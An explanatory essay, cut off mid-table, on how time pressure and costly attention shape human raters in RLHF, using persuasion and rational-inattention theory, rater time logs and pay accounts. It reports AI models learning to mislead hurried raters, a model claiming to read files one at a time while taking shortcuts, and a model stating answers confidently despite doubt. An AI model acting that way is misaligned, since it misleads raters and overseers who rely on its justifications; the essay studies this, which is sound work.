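# Rationally inattentive raters: how time pressure shapes the way AI models justify their answers

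## What does persuasion have to do with rating AI answers?

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly on human judgments. A rater, someone paid or invited to judge a model's output, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these comparisons and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones raters pick.

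Raters have limited time to read an answer closely. An answer usually comes with some justification, such as reasons, steps, sources, or a confident or doubtful tone. Raters can take in some of this at a glance, but other parts would show whether the answer is right only to someone who checked them. The economic theory of rational inattention holds that people choose how much to learn by weighing the value of information against the effort of processing it. The economic theory of persuasion concerns what an informed party will show to someone who must then act. Together, the two theories offer a way to work out what kind of justification a model learns to give when hurried people judge it.

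### Training from comparisons

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. Imitation has limits because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities like tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to copy. Most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

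Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct. But that answer was also longer, more hedged and included advice, and the dataset's preference label records only which answer won.

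The leading companies still use human comparisons, although AI judges now do part of the work. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks.

Once the comparisons are in, developers train a second model to predict them. This reward model is often a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

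P(rater picks A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute levels.

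To fit the reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If raters picked A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 1, whether the raters who chose A followed its reasoning to the end or just liked its layout.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. They do this because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained hard to raise its score can exploit the flaws without giving better answers.

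Errors can enter at each stage. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first is what developers want, such as correctness, which careful experts without a time limit could usually establish. The second is the approval of ordinary raters who have a time limit. The third is the reward model's score, which stands in for that approval. Training optimizes the score. If the score tracks approval reasonably well, the question becomes how far approval can diverge from correctness, which economists have answered precisely for one simple case.

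### The basic persuasion model

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces its model with a simple courtroom example. In the model, a sender chooses what information to produce, and a receiver sees it and acts. Here the sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the receiver is a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full outcome honestly.

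The same numbers work for a rater. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of hard question right 30% of the time, and the rater knows this. She approves an answer if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be right. Otherwise she picks a fixed fallback, which takes the place of the second answer in a real comparison. The sender wants every answer approved. Before any question arrives, it commits to a disclosure rule, which sets how often right answers and wrong answers will come with each kind of justification. The rater knows this rule too.

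If the justifications carry no information, her belief stays at 30% and she approves nothing. If they always expose the truth, she approves exactly the right answers, which is 30% of them. The sender's best rule lies in between. Every right answer gets a justification that looks clean. So do 3/7 of the wrong answers. In the other 4/7 of the wrong answers the flaw is visible. The arithmetic is then:

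- right answers that look clean: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- wrong answers that look clean: 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3
- all answers that look clean: 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6
- chance that a clean-looking answer is right: 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A clean-looking answer just meets her threshold, so she approves it, which means she approves 60% of all answers. She rejects the other 40%, which she knows for certain are wrong. At least half of the answers she approves must be right, and only 30% of all answers are right, so no disclosure rule can get her to approve more than 60%.

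She makes no mistake in reasoning anywhere in this. Like the judge in the original, she knows that the sender designed the rule to win her approval, and approving is still a reasonable response to what she sees. What she loses is the benefit of the information:

| Disclosure rule | Answers approved | Rater's verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Reveal everything | 30% | 100% |
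| Sender's best rule | 60% | 70% |

Under the sender's best rule, she is right about all of the 40% she rejects and half of the 60% she approves, or 70% overall. She would also be right 70% of the time if she rejected everything without reading it.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, reach the same result for a misaligned AI advising a human. If an answer has a probability p of being right, and p is below one half, the AI's best rule is to present a wrong answer as right with probability p/(1 − p), which is 3/7 when p is 0.3. They also consider an AI that advises on several yes-or-no questions at once. When the questions are independent, the human again gains nothing over her prior beliefs. When they are correlated, she can gain something, because the AI can no longer obscure each answer separately. Yachbes and Tardos prove that her expected number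 of correct guesses can rise by at most 50%, and they construct a case with six questions where it rises by about 26%.

All of this assumes that the judge can take in the whole report without effort, however long or technical it is. A follow-up paper, *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013), adds a cost for producing evidence, which the prosecutor bears, but reading still takes the judge no effort. At one level of that cost, the conviction rate falls from 60% to 43% because definitive proof of innocence has become too expensive to produce.

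### Training as commitment

Unlike a prosecutor, who plans a strategy, a language model can end up with a disclosure rule that no one planned, including the model. Suppose that early in training, some of a model's wrong answers contain a visible gap or an admission of doubt, while others read as smoothly as its right answers. Raters approve the smooth ones more often, so the reward model scores them higher and the next update makes them more common. After many updates, the frequencies of each kind of justification become stable for both right and wrong answers, and these frequencies are the model's disclosure rule.

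Wen and colleagues observed something close to this in fairly ordinary training. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and nothing in their prompts or data encouraged the models to mislead. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three setups, while correctness barely changed.

Telling a model how to persuade honestly may not be enough to stop this. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model practised persuasion and was rewarded only for the outcome. Some versions had a prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable strategies. Others had also trained beforehand on demonstrations free of unacceptable strategies. Both measures were brittle under further training, since the objective still rewarded any strategy that worked.

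The persuasion model also requires the sender to stick to the rule. A prosecutor who could relabel a bad result after seeing it would call every result clean, and the judge would stop listening. A trained model nearly meets this condition, because its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay fixed once developers release it. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) interpret commitment the same way in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, as developers fixing the weights of a particular version and deploying it. In *Signaling with Commitment*, Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2023) include algorithms and AI, along with contracts and reputation, among the things that could bind a sender.

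The analogy is weakest on what the rater knows. Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows every model's rule for conversation. A rater may see only a few answers from a version that is still changing, and may never find out which were right. *Bayesian Persuasion* gives some real cases where the receiver can know the rule, such as a school with a published grading policy, but there is no such document for a model's habits. Raters could learn the rule through the model's reputation if they pooled what they learned. Without reputation, according to *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a sender can profit by announcing a respectable rule and using an exploitative one.

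Boleslavsky and Shadmehr consider naive investors, who read a financial rating as if the rating policy were honest. A naive rater would likewise take every clean-looking justification as proof of a right answer. Making every answer look clean would then be the best way to win her approval, and she would approve 100% of answers. The 60% ceiling therefore holds only for raters who know how often clean-looking answers are wrong. During training, such raters would stop approving clean-looking answers altogether once more than 3/7 of the wrong answers looked clean.

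The prosecutor's duty to report honestly has no firm counterpart either, since a model's text can misdescribe what the model did. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) instructed models to open a set of files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and took a shortcut in each. Nine people who read only the text did not correctly identify any of the fifteen sessions in which a model had complied. The samples are small, but a rater clearly cannot confirm a justification such as "I read each file" by rereading the answer.

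Finally, the model may lack information about whether its answer is right. Kamenica and Gentzkow partly address this by treating the best information the sender could produce as if it were the truth, so that the sender only decides how much of it to blur. The maximum share of answers the model can get approved then depends on how well it can sort them by how likely they are to be right. Suppose it can only divide them into two equal piles, with half of the answers right in the better pile and a tenth in the worse. It is still right 30% of the time overall, but adding anything from the worse pile to the better one would put the mixture below the rater's threshold, so it can get at most 50% of its answers approved. Current models do seem to have some information of this kind and to leave it out of what they write. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an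 answer confidently although it was unsure.

So the persuasion model is a usable first description of what training on human approval selects for, but it relies on an unrealistic reader. Replacing that reader raises the questions of how to model a rater who has little time and which justifications such a rater rewards.

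## How much time do raters have for each comparison?

Raters usually spend minutes comparing two long answers. They spend seconds only when the material is very short, such as a pair of image captions. Whether a few minutes is enough depends on how much there is to read and check.

### Logged times

Four recent studies recorded how long raters took. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had raters compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document, such as a news article or a research paper. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers judge legal work written by an AI model. Seven students of English and psychology compared short stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). In the smallest task, from *Modeling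 Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), Minni, Zhang and colleagues asked eight people which of two captions fitted an image better.

| Task | Study | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two captions for one image | Minni and colleagues | 9.5 (average) |
| Choose between two pieces of legal work | Yang and colleagues | 115 (median) |
| Score one piece of legal work against set criteria | Yang and colleagues | 284 (median) |
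| Compare two 500-word stories in six respects | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | 108 to 418 (each rater's median) |
| Choose between two long answers | CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 |
| Choose between them and mark good and bad passages | CH-Wang and colleagues | 455 |

A fresh comparison would probably take longer than the lawyers' median of 115 seconds. Each lawyer saw three versions of a document and compared all three possible pairs, so by the last pair she had already read both versions in it. A lawyer who spent the median time on each pair spent just under six minutes on the three versions together. At 238 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading, she could read about 1,400 words in that time if she spent all of it reading.

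The lawyers had no strict time limit. Yang and colleagues encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgment, and the median comparison took about two minutes. Yang and colleagues note that this speed may partly reflect shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document. If so, even experts with time to spare may choose to stop early, and a longer limit alone would not make them read more.

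In the story study, raters spent very different amounts of time on the same task. The two stories in a pair totalled a little over 1,000 words. The fastest rater's median was 108 seconds, so reading every word would have required nearly 600 words a minute, with no time left for the six judgments. The researchers kept this rater's data, noting that the rater was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace and that excluding the data changed the overall results by at most 1.9 percentage points. That is a fair defence of the averages, but it doesn't establish that the rater read everything.

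Each of these raters received a flat $100 for 60 pairs. If every pair had taken them their own median time, the fastest rater would have earned about $55 an hour and the slowest about $14. With a flat fee like this, taking the time to read carefully lowers a rater's hourly pay, even when there is no deadline.

In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking passages and ticking reasons for liking or disliking them added only 36 seconds to the plain choice. Yet raters marked about ten passages and ticked about forty boxes per pair, which they could hardly have done in 36 seconds on top of the normal work. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that a plain choice already required raters to read both answers carefully and reason about what they preferred, so marking passages mostly recorded that reasoning.

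Reading also explains why choosing between captions was barely quicker than scoring a single one, which took 10.2 seconds, because a comparison involves about twice as much text. Minni and colleagues cite a related experiment on paintings, with no captions to read, in which a comparison took 10 seconds and a direct score took 27.

All of these logs are imperfect measures of attention because they record how long a task was open, and a rater may have spent part of that time away from the screen. To reduce this problem, CH-Wang and colleagues dropped outliers, and Yang and colleagues left out 56 records of more than 30 minutes. Both steps are sensible, but they could also remove a few people who were reading slowly.

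### Timers and pay

The people in these studies worked for researchers. Employers or their clients often set time limits for commercial raters, and most public information about those limits comes from workers.

The largest set of figures is in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, carried out between April and July 2025. The union has an interest in documenting bad conditions, and it found respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The respondents also included content moderators and writers, so the percentages aren't specific to answer comparisons.

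With those reservations in mind, 69% of respondents reported having to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of that group felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently.

In the interviews that accompany the survey, workers mention five minutes per task several times. One worker on Google projects described checking facts all day under close monitoring, with five minutes for each task. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, recalled projects that averaged five minutes per task, where the text to read, grade and comment on was as long as an essay. These individual accounts don't establish a standard time for the industry.

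Rules for tasks that run over time also vary. A worker for Telus, which supplies raters to Google, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a task with a five-minute estimate pays for five minutes even if it takes ten. At the $14 an hour another Telus worker earned, that task pays about $1.17, so a worker who takes ten minutes earns the equivalent of $7 an hour. On some Outlier projects, workers lost no pay for extra minutes until the task reached a maximum time, which could be an hour. The task then expired and they received nothing.

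Deadlines were sometimes shorter in the early days of chatbots. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reported on documents that gave Google's raters as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Under the guidelines, raters could rely on what they already knew or a "quick web search", and they did not need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness. One sample answer about Michael Jackson gave the wrong year for a film, and the guidelines treated this as a minor error in context.

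Google replied that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. That is a reasonable point about the product as a whole, but a rater who judges only presentation can still reward a false answer.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a more recent report on OpenAI, describes a somewhat different pressure. The contractors in the report read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. The prompt can include a whole conversation, so a rater may have a lot to read before the first answer.

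A second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), also by Cox, reports that OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some review the others' work, and their employers tell them to treat very fast completion as a possible sign of AI use. A rater on these projects can therefore get into trouble for being too quick, while many workers in the union's survey worried about being too slow.

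Giving such raters more time would not necessarily make them more attentive. One contractor told Cox of using AI for a "little boost" and losing the job over it. Another, who has worked on models for several companies, described ignoring the answers and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst one. These anecdotes don't show how common either habit is, but they do show that raters can spend far less time reading than they spend on the task.

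### Open voting sites

LMArena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Its voters are unpaid, and no employer sets them a deadline. They should be discussed separately because the most striking claim about hurried judgment is about them.

According to Surge AI, LMArena's voters spend two seconds skimming before they click. Surge AI is a competitor that sells human evaluation of AI models, and it made the claim in a polemical blog post without timing data. If the figure is literal, voters have time to read about eight words, or four from each answer. They could notice the length and layout but could hardly follow an argument.

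The claim is somewhat plausible. As Surge AI points out, volunteers have no incentive to be thoughtful, and the site doesn't remove people who repeatedly miss false statements. Visitors also write their own prompts, so they can start on the answers without first working out what someone else wanted. But none of this establishes how many seconds they spend on each comparison.

Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This is weak evidence of haste, because people who take longer also disagree often. In Yang and colleagues' study, a lawyer's preferred quality level matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in only 66% of cases. A log of the time between the answers appearing and the vote would be much better evidence. Without such data, the two-second figure is best read as a competitor's rhetorical estimate.

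### Time left for checking

Raters who are paid to compare long answers spend far more than a few seconds on each comparison, but they may still be in a hurry because reading takes up most of that time.

At 238 words a minute, a rater needs 1,000 / 238 = 4.2 minutes, or 252 seconds, to read two 500-word answers once. A five-minute timer then leaves 48 seconds to read the prompt, check anything doubtful and decide. A rater who reads 200 words a minute would have no time left for this, and one who reads 300 would have 100 seconds.

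Now suppose each answer makes ten claims that a rater could look up, and that looking one up takes 45 seconds. Both numbers are only for illustration. Ignoring the time for the prompt and the decision, the time budgets from earlier in this section would work out as follows:

| Time for the comparison | Where the figure comes from | Left after reading | Left per claim | Claims she could look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
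| 3 minutes | Shortest deadline for Google's raters in 2023 | None, with 286 words unread | 0 seconds | 0 of 20 |
| 5 minutes | US data workers' accounts | 48 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 1 of 20 |
| 419 seconds | Logged time for two long answers | 167 seconds | 8.3 seconds | 3 of 20 |
| 20 minutes | Suggested maximum for the lawyers | 948 seconds | 47 seconds | 20 of 20 |

Going from five minutes to 20 gives the rater four times as long for the comparison but about 20 times as long for checking. Shortening the answers has a similar effect. If each were 250 words, reading both would take 126 seconds, leaving 174 seconds of the five minutes for checking. Total time per comparison is therefore a poor measure of how hurried a rater is.

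Time per claim is a better measure, but how long a claim takes to check also matters. The captions in Minni and colleagues' study are about ten words long, so reading two of them takes roughly five seconds. That leaves about four and a half seconds for checking, or a little over two per caption, close to the 2.4 seconds per claim under a five-minute timer. Two seconds is often enough for a caption, because the image is on the screen and a glance shows whether there is a blue umbrella next to the fence. The raters' majority choice matched the reference ratings on all ten questions. Opening a cited paper and checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it takes far longer than two seconds.

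So raters of long answers have little time per claim compared with the time a check takes. Under the five-minute timer in the example, a rater can look up one claim out of twenty. If exactly one of them is false and she picks at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. Her odds improve if something in the answers leads her to the false claim, and worsen if the wording or layout draws her attention to true ones.

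## How does a rater decide when attention is costly?

A rater who has time to look up one claim out of twenty must decide which claim to check and whether checking it is worth the effort. Rational inattention is a theory of both decisions. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people whose observations can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, instead deducted from people's payoffs for each unit of information they used, and worked out how people choose among a few options. Their model suits raters, who usually choose between two options.

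The rater starts with some belief about the answers. She decides what to find out, finds it out, and gives her verdict. Matějka and McKay put no limits on what she can find out, so she can check one date carefully and ignore the rest, or skim everything for signs of trouble. But any reduction in her uncertainty has a cost, and she picks the plan that maximises

expected payoff − κ × I

Here I is the amount of information she takes in, and κ, the attention cost, is the price of one unit.

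### Measuring information

The quantity I is called mutual information, and it is the average amount by which reading reduces her uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

I = H(her belief before reading) − average of H(her belief after reading)

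For an answer that is either right or wrong, H is 0.69 when the rater thinks the odds are even, 0.58 when she is 73% sure, and 0 when she is certain. Matějka and McKay point out that I is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would expect to need to learn that much. A question whose two answers are equally likely provides 0.69 units of information.

Suppose a model is right half the time, the rater gains 1 for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, and κ is 1. Checking until she is certain would raise her expected gain from 0.5 to 1, but the attention this takes would subtract 0.69. Reading until she is 73% sure would raise her expected gain by 0.23, and the attention would subtract only 0.69 − 0.58 = 0.11. She is better off reading a little and accepting that she will be wrong about a quarter of the time.

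The rater also never spends attention on distinguishing between two findings that lead to the same choice, as Matějka and McKay prove. If she only has to pick the better answer, she will therefore not find out how much better it is.

### The choice rule

The best plan produces a simple formula for her choices. Suppose that in some situation, such as A being right and B wrong, she becomes slightly more likely to pick A. Her payoff rises in proportion to u_A − u_B, the difference between what the two choices are worth to her in that situation. Her information bill rises too, because her choices now depend more closely on the facts. The extra cost is κ times the gap between her log odds of picking A in this situation and her log odds of picking A in general. At the best plan the gain equals the cost, so

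ln [P(picks A) / P(picks B)] = η + (u_A − u_B) / κ

The default, η, is the log odds that she picks A, before accounting for the facts of the case. Matějka and McKay show that it depends on her prior beliefs and on κ, but not on which answer is better in that case.

If she has no reason to favour either answer in advance, η is zero and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models. The difference in scores, r_A − r_B, is then the difference in payoffs divided by κ. A score difference of 1 could come from a payoff difference of 1 with κ at 1, or from a payoff difference of 3 with κ at 3. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies the same rule to raters of AI answers, with β for 1/κ and the effects of order and format included in η. Xing presents the rule as a simplified description motivated by the theory, because the exact derivation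 holds only when the rater is unsure beforehand and sometimes picks each answer.

### Approving without looking

Go back to a single answer that is right or wrong, with a payoff of 1 for judging it correctly. If the rater finishes reading with belief b that it is right, her chance of a correct verdict is the larger of b and 1 − b. Her total, leaving out a term that depends only on where she started, is

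max(b, 1 − b) + κH(b)

Above one half, this rises with b until ln [b / (1 − b)] = 1/κ and then falls. She therefore approves when her belief reaches

γ = e^(1/κ) / (1 + e^(1/κ))

and by symmetry she rejects when it falls to 1 − γ. If she looks at all, her verdict is correct with probability γ. That is 0.88 when κ is 0.5, 0.73 when κ is 1, and 0.62 when κ is 2.

Her starting belief doesn't appear in the formula for γ. It determines whether she reads the answer and how often she approves or rejects. If she starts out believing the answer is right with a probability above γ, reading isn't worth the attention it takes, and she approves straight away. If that probability is below 1 − γ, she rejects straight away. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, calls this a threshold belief.

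A model's record is a natural starting belief. The choice rule gives the share of the model's wrong answers that she approves:

| Model's record | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 60% right | 19% | 48% | 86% |
| 70% right | 30% | 84% | 100% |
| 80% right | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% right | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model with a good record therefore gets less scrutiny, and the record it needs to avoid scrutiny altogether falls as attention becomes more costly. If time pressure raises the cost of attention, κ, from 0.5 to 2, that record falls from 88% to 62%, though a higher κ only roughly represents the effect of a hard deadline.

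The middle column implies that a rater can approve more wrong answers when the model improves. Suppose κ is 1 and a model goes from 50% right to 70%. The rater's verdicts are correct 73% of the time in both cases, because she uses the improvement to save effort and takes in only about a quarter as much information as before. But the wrong answers she approves rise from 13% of all answers to 25%.

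The rater checks answers most closely when the model is right about half the time, and less closely when it is right more or less often than that. For the model from the first section, which is right only 30% of the time, she would approve 24% of answers at a κ of 0.5 and 7% at a κ of 1. At a κ of 2 she would reject every answer without reading it.

Some field evidence supports this pattern, though it concerns people rather than answers. Dean's lecture *Rational Inattention in Economic Choice* sets out a theory in which landlords, who would accept an average applicant, give more attention to applicants from a group they think worse of, while employers, who would reject an average applicant, give them less. The lecture describes an experiment in which researchers sent out applications under randomly assigned names and recorded who opened the attached CVs. Landlords opened CVs with Roma names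 significantly more often than CVs with names typical of the white majority, but employers did not. Opening a CV is a crude measure of attention, but the landlords do seem to have spent less effort on the applicants they already expected to accept.

When a rater compares two answers from the same model, the model's record gives her no reason to favour either. But a surface cue, a feature she can take in at a glance, can tip her belief before she reads. If she has found that the longer answer is better three times out of four, and κ is 1, her starting belief of 75% is above the 73% threshold for skipping the reading, so she picks the longer answer without reading either.

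### What is the rater's payoff?

So far we have assumed that the rater gains 1 for being correct. Xing similarly assumes that the rater's payoff matches the criterion the task's organiser intends. This assumption is convenient but doubtful for many paid raters.

Let w be what a correct verdict is worth to her. The threshold becomes e^(w/κ) / (1 + e^(w/κ)), so doubling w has the same effect as halving κ. Matějka and McKay note that raising the stakes is equivalent to making information easier to acquire. If an employer pays her for correctness, w is at least the size of that payment. But the employer can pay for correctness only where someone already knows the right verdict.

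A flat fee per comparison adds nothing to w. If the rater also has no other reason to care, w is zero and γ is 50%, so she learns nothing and her choices follow the default. Most people probably care somewhat about doing the job properly, or worry about losing it, which keeps w above zero. But a flat fee also raises κ, because a rater who could earn $14 an hour gives up 23 cents with each extra minute of reading.

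Paying raters to agree with each other can reward them for not reading, even though careful raters should tend to agree. Suppose raters always pick the longer of two answers, and length is unrelated to which one is right. They always agree with each other but are correct only half the time. If one rater starts reading properly and always finds the right answer, she matches the others in only half of the comparisons, so her pay falls by half even if reading took no effort. To be paid for every comparison, she has to predict what the others will pick, which she can do at a glance from the length of the answers. Any other cue would work as well, provided the others can see it and use it too.

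Careful reading can also collapse without anyone intending it to. Suppose the raters start by reading, with κ at 1, and each is independently correct 73% of the time. A rater who gets 1 for matching a colleague now earns an average of 0.73 for the right answer and 0.27 for the wrong one. The difference is 0.46, compared with 1 if her employer paid for correctness. With less at stake, she reads only until she is 61% sure. Once the others do the same, the difference shrinks again, and her accuracy falls to 56%, then 53%, and continues towards 50%. With these payoffs and even starting odds, this decline towards 50% happens whenever κ is 0.5 or more.

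When checking takes little effort, paying raters for agreement works well. At a κ of 0.25, raters who start out reading carefully settle at an accuracy of about 98%, the same as if their employer paid for correctness. They could still all settle on judging by length, but nothing pushes them towards it. Paying for agreement is therefore safest for claims that a rater can test in seconds, and riskiest for long arguments, where an employer would most like a second opinion. Some contractors on OpenAI's projects review the work of others. A rater whose standing depends on such a review has a similar reason to predict the reviewer's verdict.

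### Tests in the laboratory

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) tested the theory with students at New York University and Columbia. Each student saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit and no fee for looking. Students gained nothing by finishing early, because everyone had to stay until the last person was done. Anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time, but very few did.

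Dean and Neligh tested whether people adjust their attention or see the screen through a fixed amount of noise. Twenty-eight students chose between a certain 50 points and an option that paid slightly more than 50 if the screen showed 51 red balls and less than 50 if it showed 49. The points were chances to win a cash prize. Students had little to gain from looking closely, and when there were 51 red balls they took the second option only 28% of the time. Adding a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, gave them a good reason to look. Students who found that there were 51 chose the second option instead, and its share doubled to 56%. If the noise were fixed, adding an option could not have increased the share of an existing one.

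Another experiment varied the reward. Fifty-two students judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls for 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, with 50 rounds at each level. The two numbers were equally likely. Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95. For 81% of the students, choices showed no significant departure from the general theory, which does not assume a particular form for the cost of attention.

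The specific cost used so far, κ times mutual information, did much worse. Under the choice rule, log odds should rise in proportion to the reward. An accuracy of 67% corresponds to log odds of 0.71, so a reward 19 times as large should raise them to 13.5, with practically no mistakes. The actual log odds at 95 points were 1.10. Differences between people could explain some of this gap, since an average over people with different costs responds more slowly than any one of them. But Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the formula predicts, and 8 showed a significantly stronger one.

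An employer who pays more for correct verdicts should make raters more careful, but probably by much less than the formula implies.

An experiment by Dean and Neligh partly supported the prediction about approving without looking. Fifty-four students judged whether there were 47 or 53 red balls for $10, and were told in advance that one number had a probability of 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. The rounds at 50% were used to estimate each student's threshold. Students whose threshold was clearly below the stated probability should have stopped looking and always bet on the more likely number.

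| Stated probability | Always made the likelier bet: threshold clearly below it | Always made the likelier bet: threshold at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 3% |
| 75% | 46% | 10% |
| 85% | 41% | 14% |

The students who should have stopped looking were much more likely to stop, but more than half of them kept looking. The test is strict, since a single bet on the less likely number in 50 rounds counts as a failure. The groups in the middle column were also small, with only 9, 15 and 24 people. I think the results support the tendency but not a sharp cut-off, so the 100% entries in the earlier table are probably too high. The students' thresholds varied widely, with a quarter below 60% and 29% at 85% or more, so a single κ for a whole pool of raters would be a rough average.

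The mutual-information cost's most serious failure for rating answers came in an experiment where 23 students judged whether more than 50 balls were red. In one version, the number of red balls ranged from 41 to 60, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each additional ball of distance from 50. Under a mutual-information cost, students should have done as well with 51 red balls as with 60, because the payoff for a correct choice was the same throughout.

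Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention* that mutual information is the right cost if a person can ask for exactly the fact she needs, such as which colour has more balls. Someone who has to judge the screen by eye can't do that, and a rater reading an answer usually can't either. A wrong sign in the middle of a derivation and an answer in the wrong language may matter equally to her verdict, but noticing the wrong sign takes far more work. Dean and Neligh fit their data better with a cost that is higher for telling apart situations that look alike and that lets accuracy respond more slowly to rewards. For a rater, this means that κ has to vary with the kind of flaw, and that she will tend to miss subtle errors.

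### Does anyone actually calculate this?

One objection is that no rater solves an optimisation problem before reading. If her attention is scarce, she is unlikely to have enough to work out how best to use it. She would also have to know how useful a piece of information is before reading it.

Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory is an "as-if model". A person can work out once what to look for and then reuse that routine, or develop a good routine through experience. Their example is a manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day and knows which lines to look at. They expect the theory to fit repeated decisions better than new, quick, one-off ones. If they are right, it should describe a full-time rater better than a visitor who votes once on a public site.

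This reply is partly right, but experience can improve a routine only if it comes with feedback. The manager eventually sees how the people she hired turn out, whereas a rater may never learn which of her verdicts were correct. She does learn every week how much she earned and whether anyone complained. Her habits are therefore likely to be better at earning money and avoiding complaints than at producing correct verdicts, and the "as if" argument is strongest for the payoff she can observe.

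A rater's belief about the model's record can also be wrong. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the theory doesn't require accurate starting beliefs, and that mistaken ones do extra damage because they also misdirect attention. A rater with κ at 1 who believes that a model is right 80% of the time, when it is really right 50% of the time, approves everything unread. Half of her verdicts are correct, but 73% would have been if she had read the answers. Since she doesn't read them, she won't find the errors that would change her mind.

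## Is a time limit the same as a cost of attention?

A rater may be equally accurate on one kind of comparison under a timer and under a cost of attention, yet behave in opposite ways on another kind. A rater who faces a cost of attention decides how much to read, whereas a timer stops her at a fixed moment and may impose no cost on reading before then.

### A price or a ceiling

In the rational inattention model from the last section, each unit of information the rater takes in lowers its payoff by κ. Sims's original version instead limits how much information the rater can take in. The rater chooses the best plan within that limit, with no penalty for using all of it.

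Suppose a model is right half the time and a rater gains 1 for a correct verdict. If κ is 0.5, she reads until she is 88% sure, which takes 0.328 units of information. A second rater pays nothing for attention but can take in at most 0.328 units per answer, so she also reaches 88%. Their verdicts look the same until something changes:

| Situation | Verdicts correct, price of 0.5 per unit | Verdicts correct, ceiling of 0.328 units |
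|---|---|---|
| Model right 50% of the time | 88% | 88% |
| Same model, reward doubled | 98% | 88% |
| Same model, two unrelated questions about each answer | 88% on each | 78% on each |
| Model right 90% of the time | 90% | 100% |

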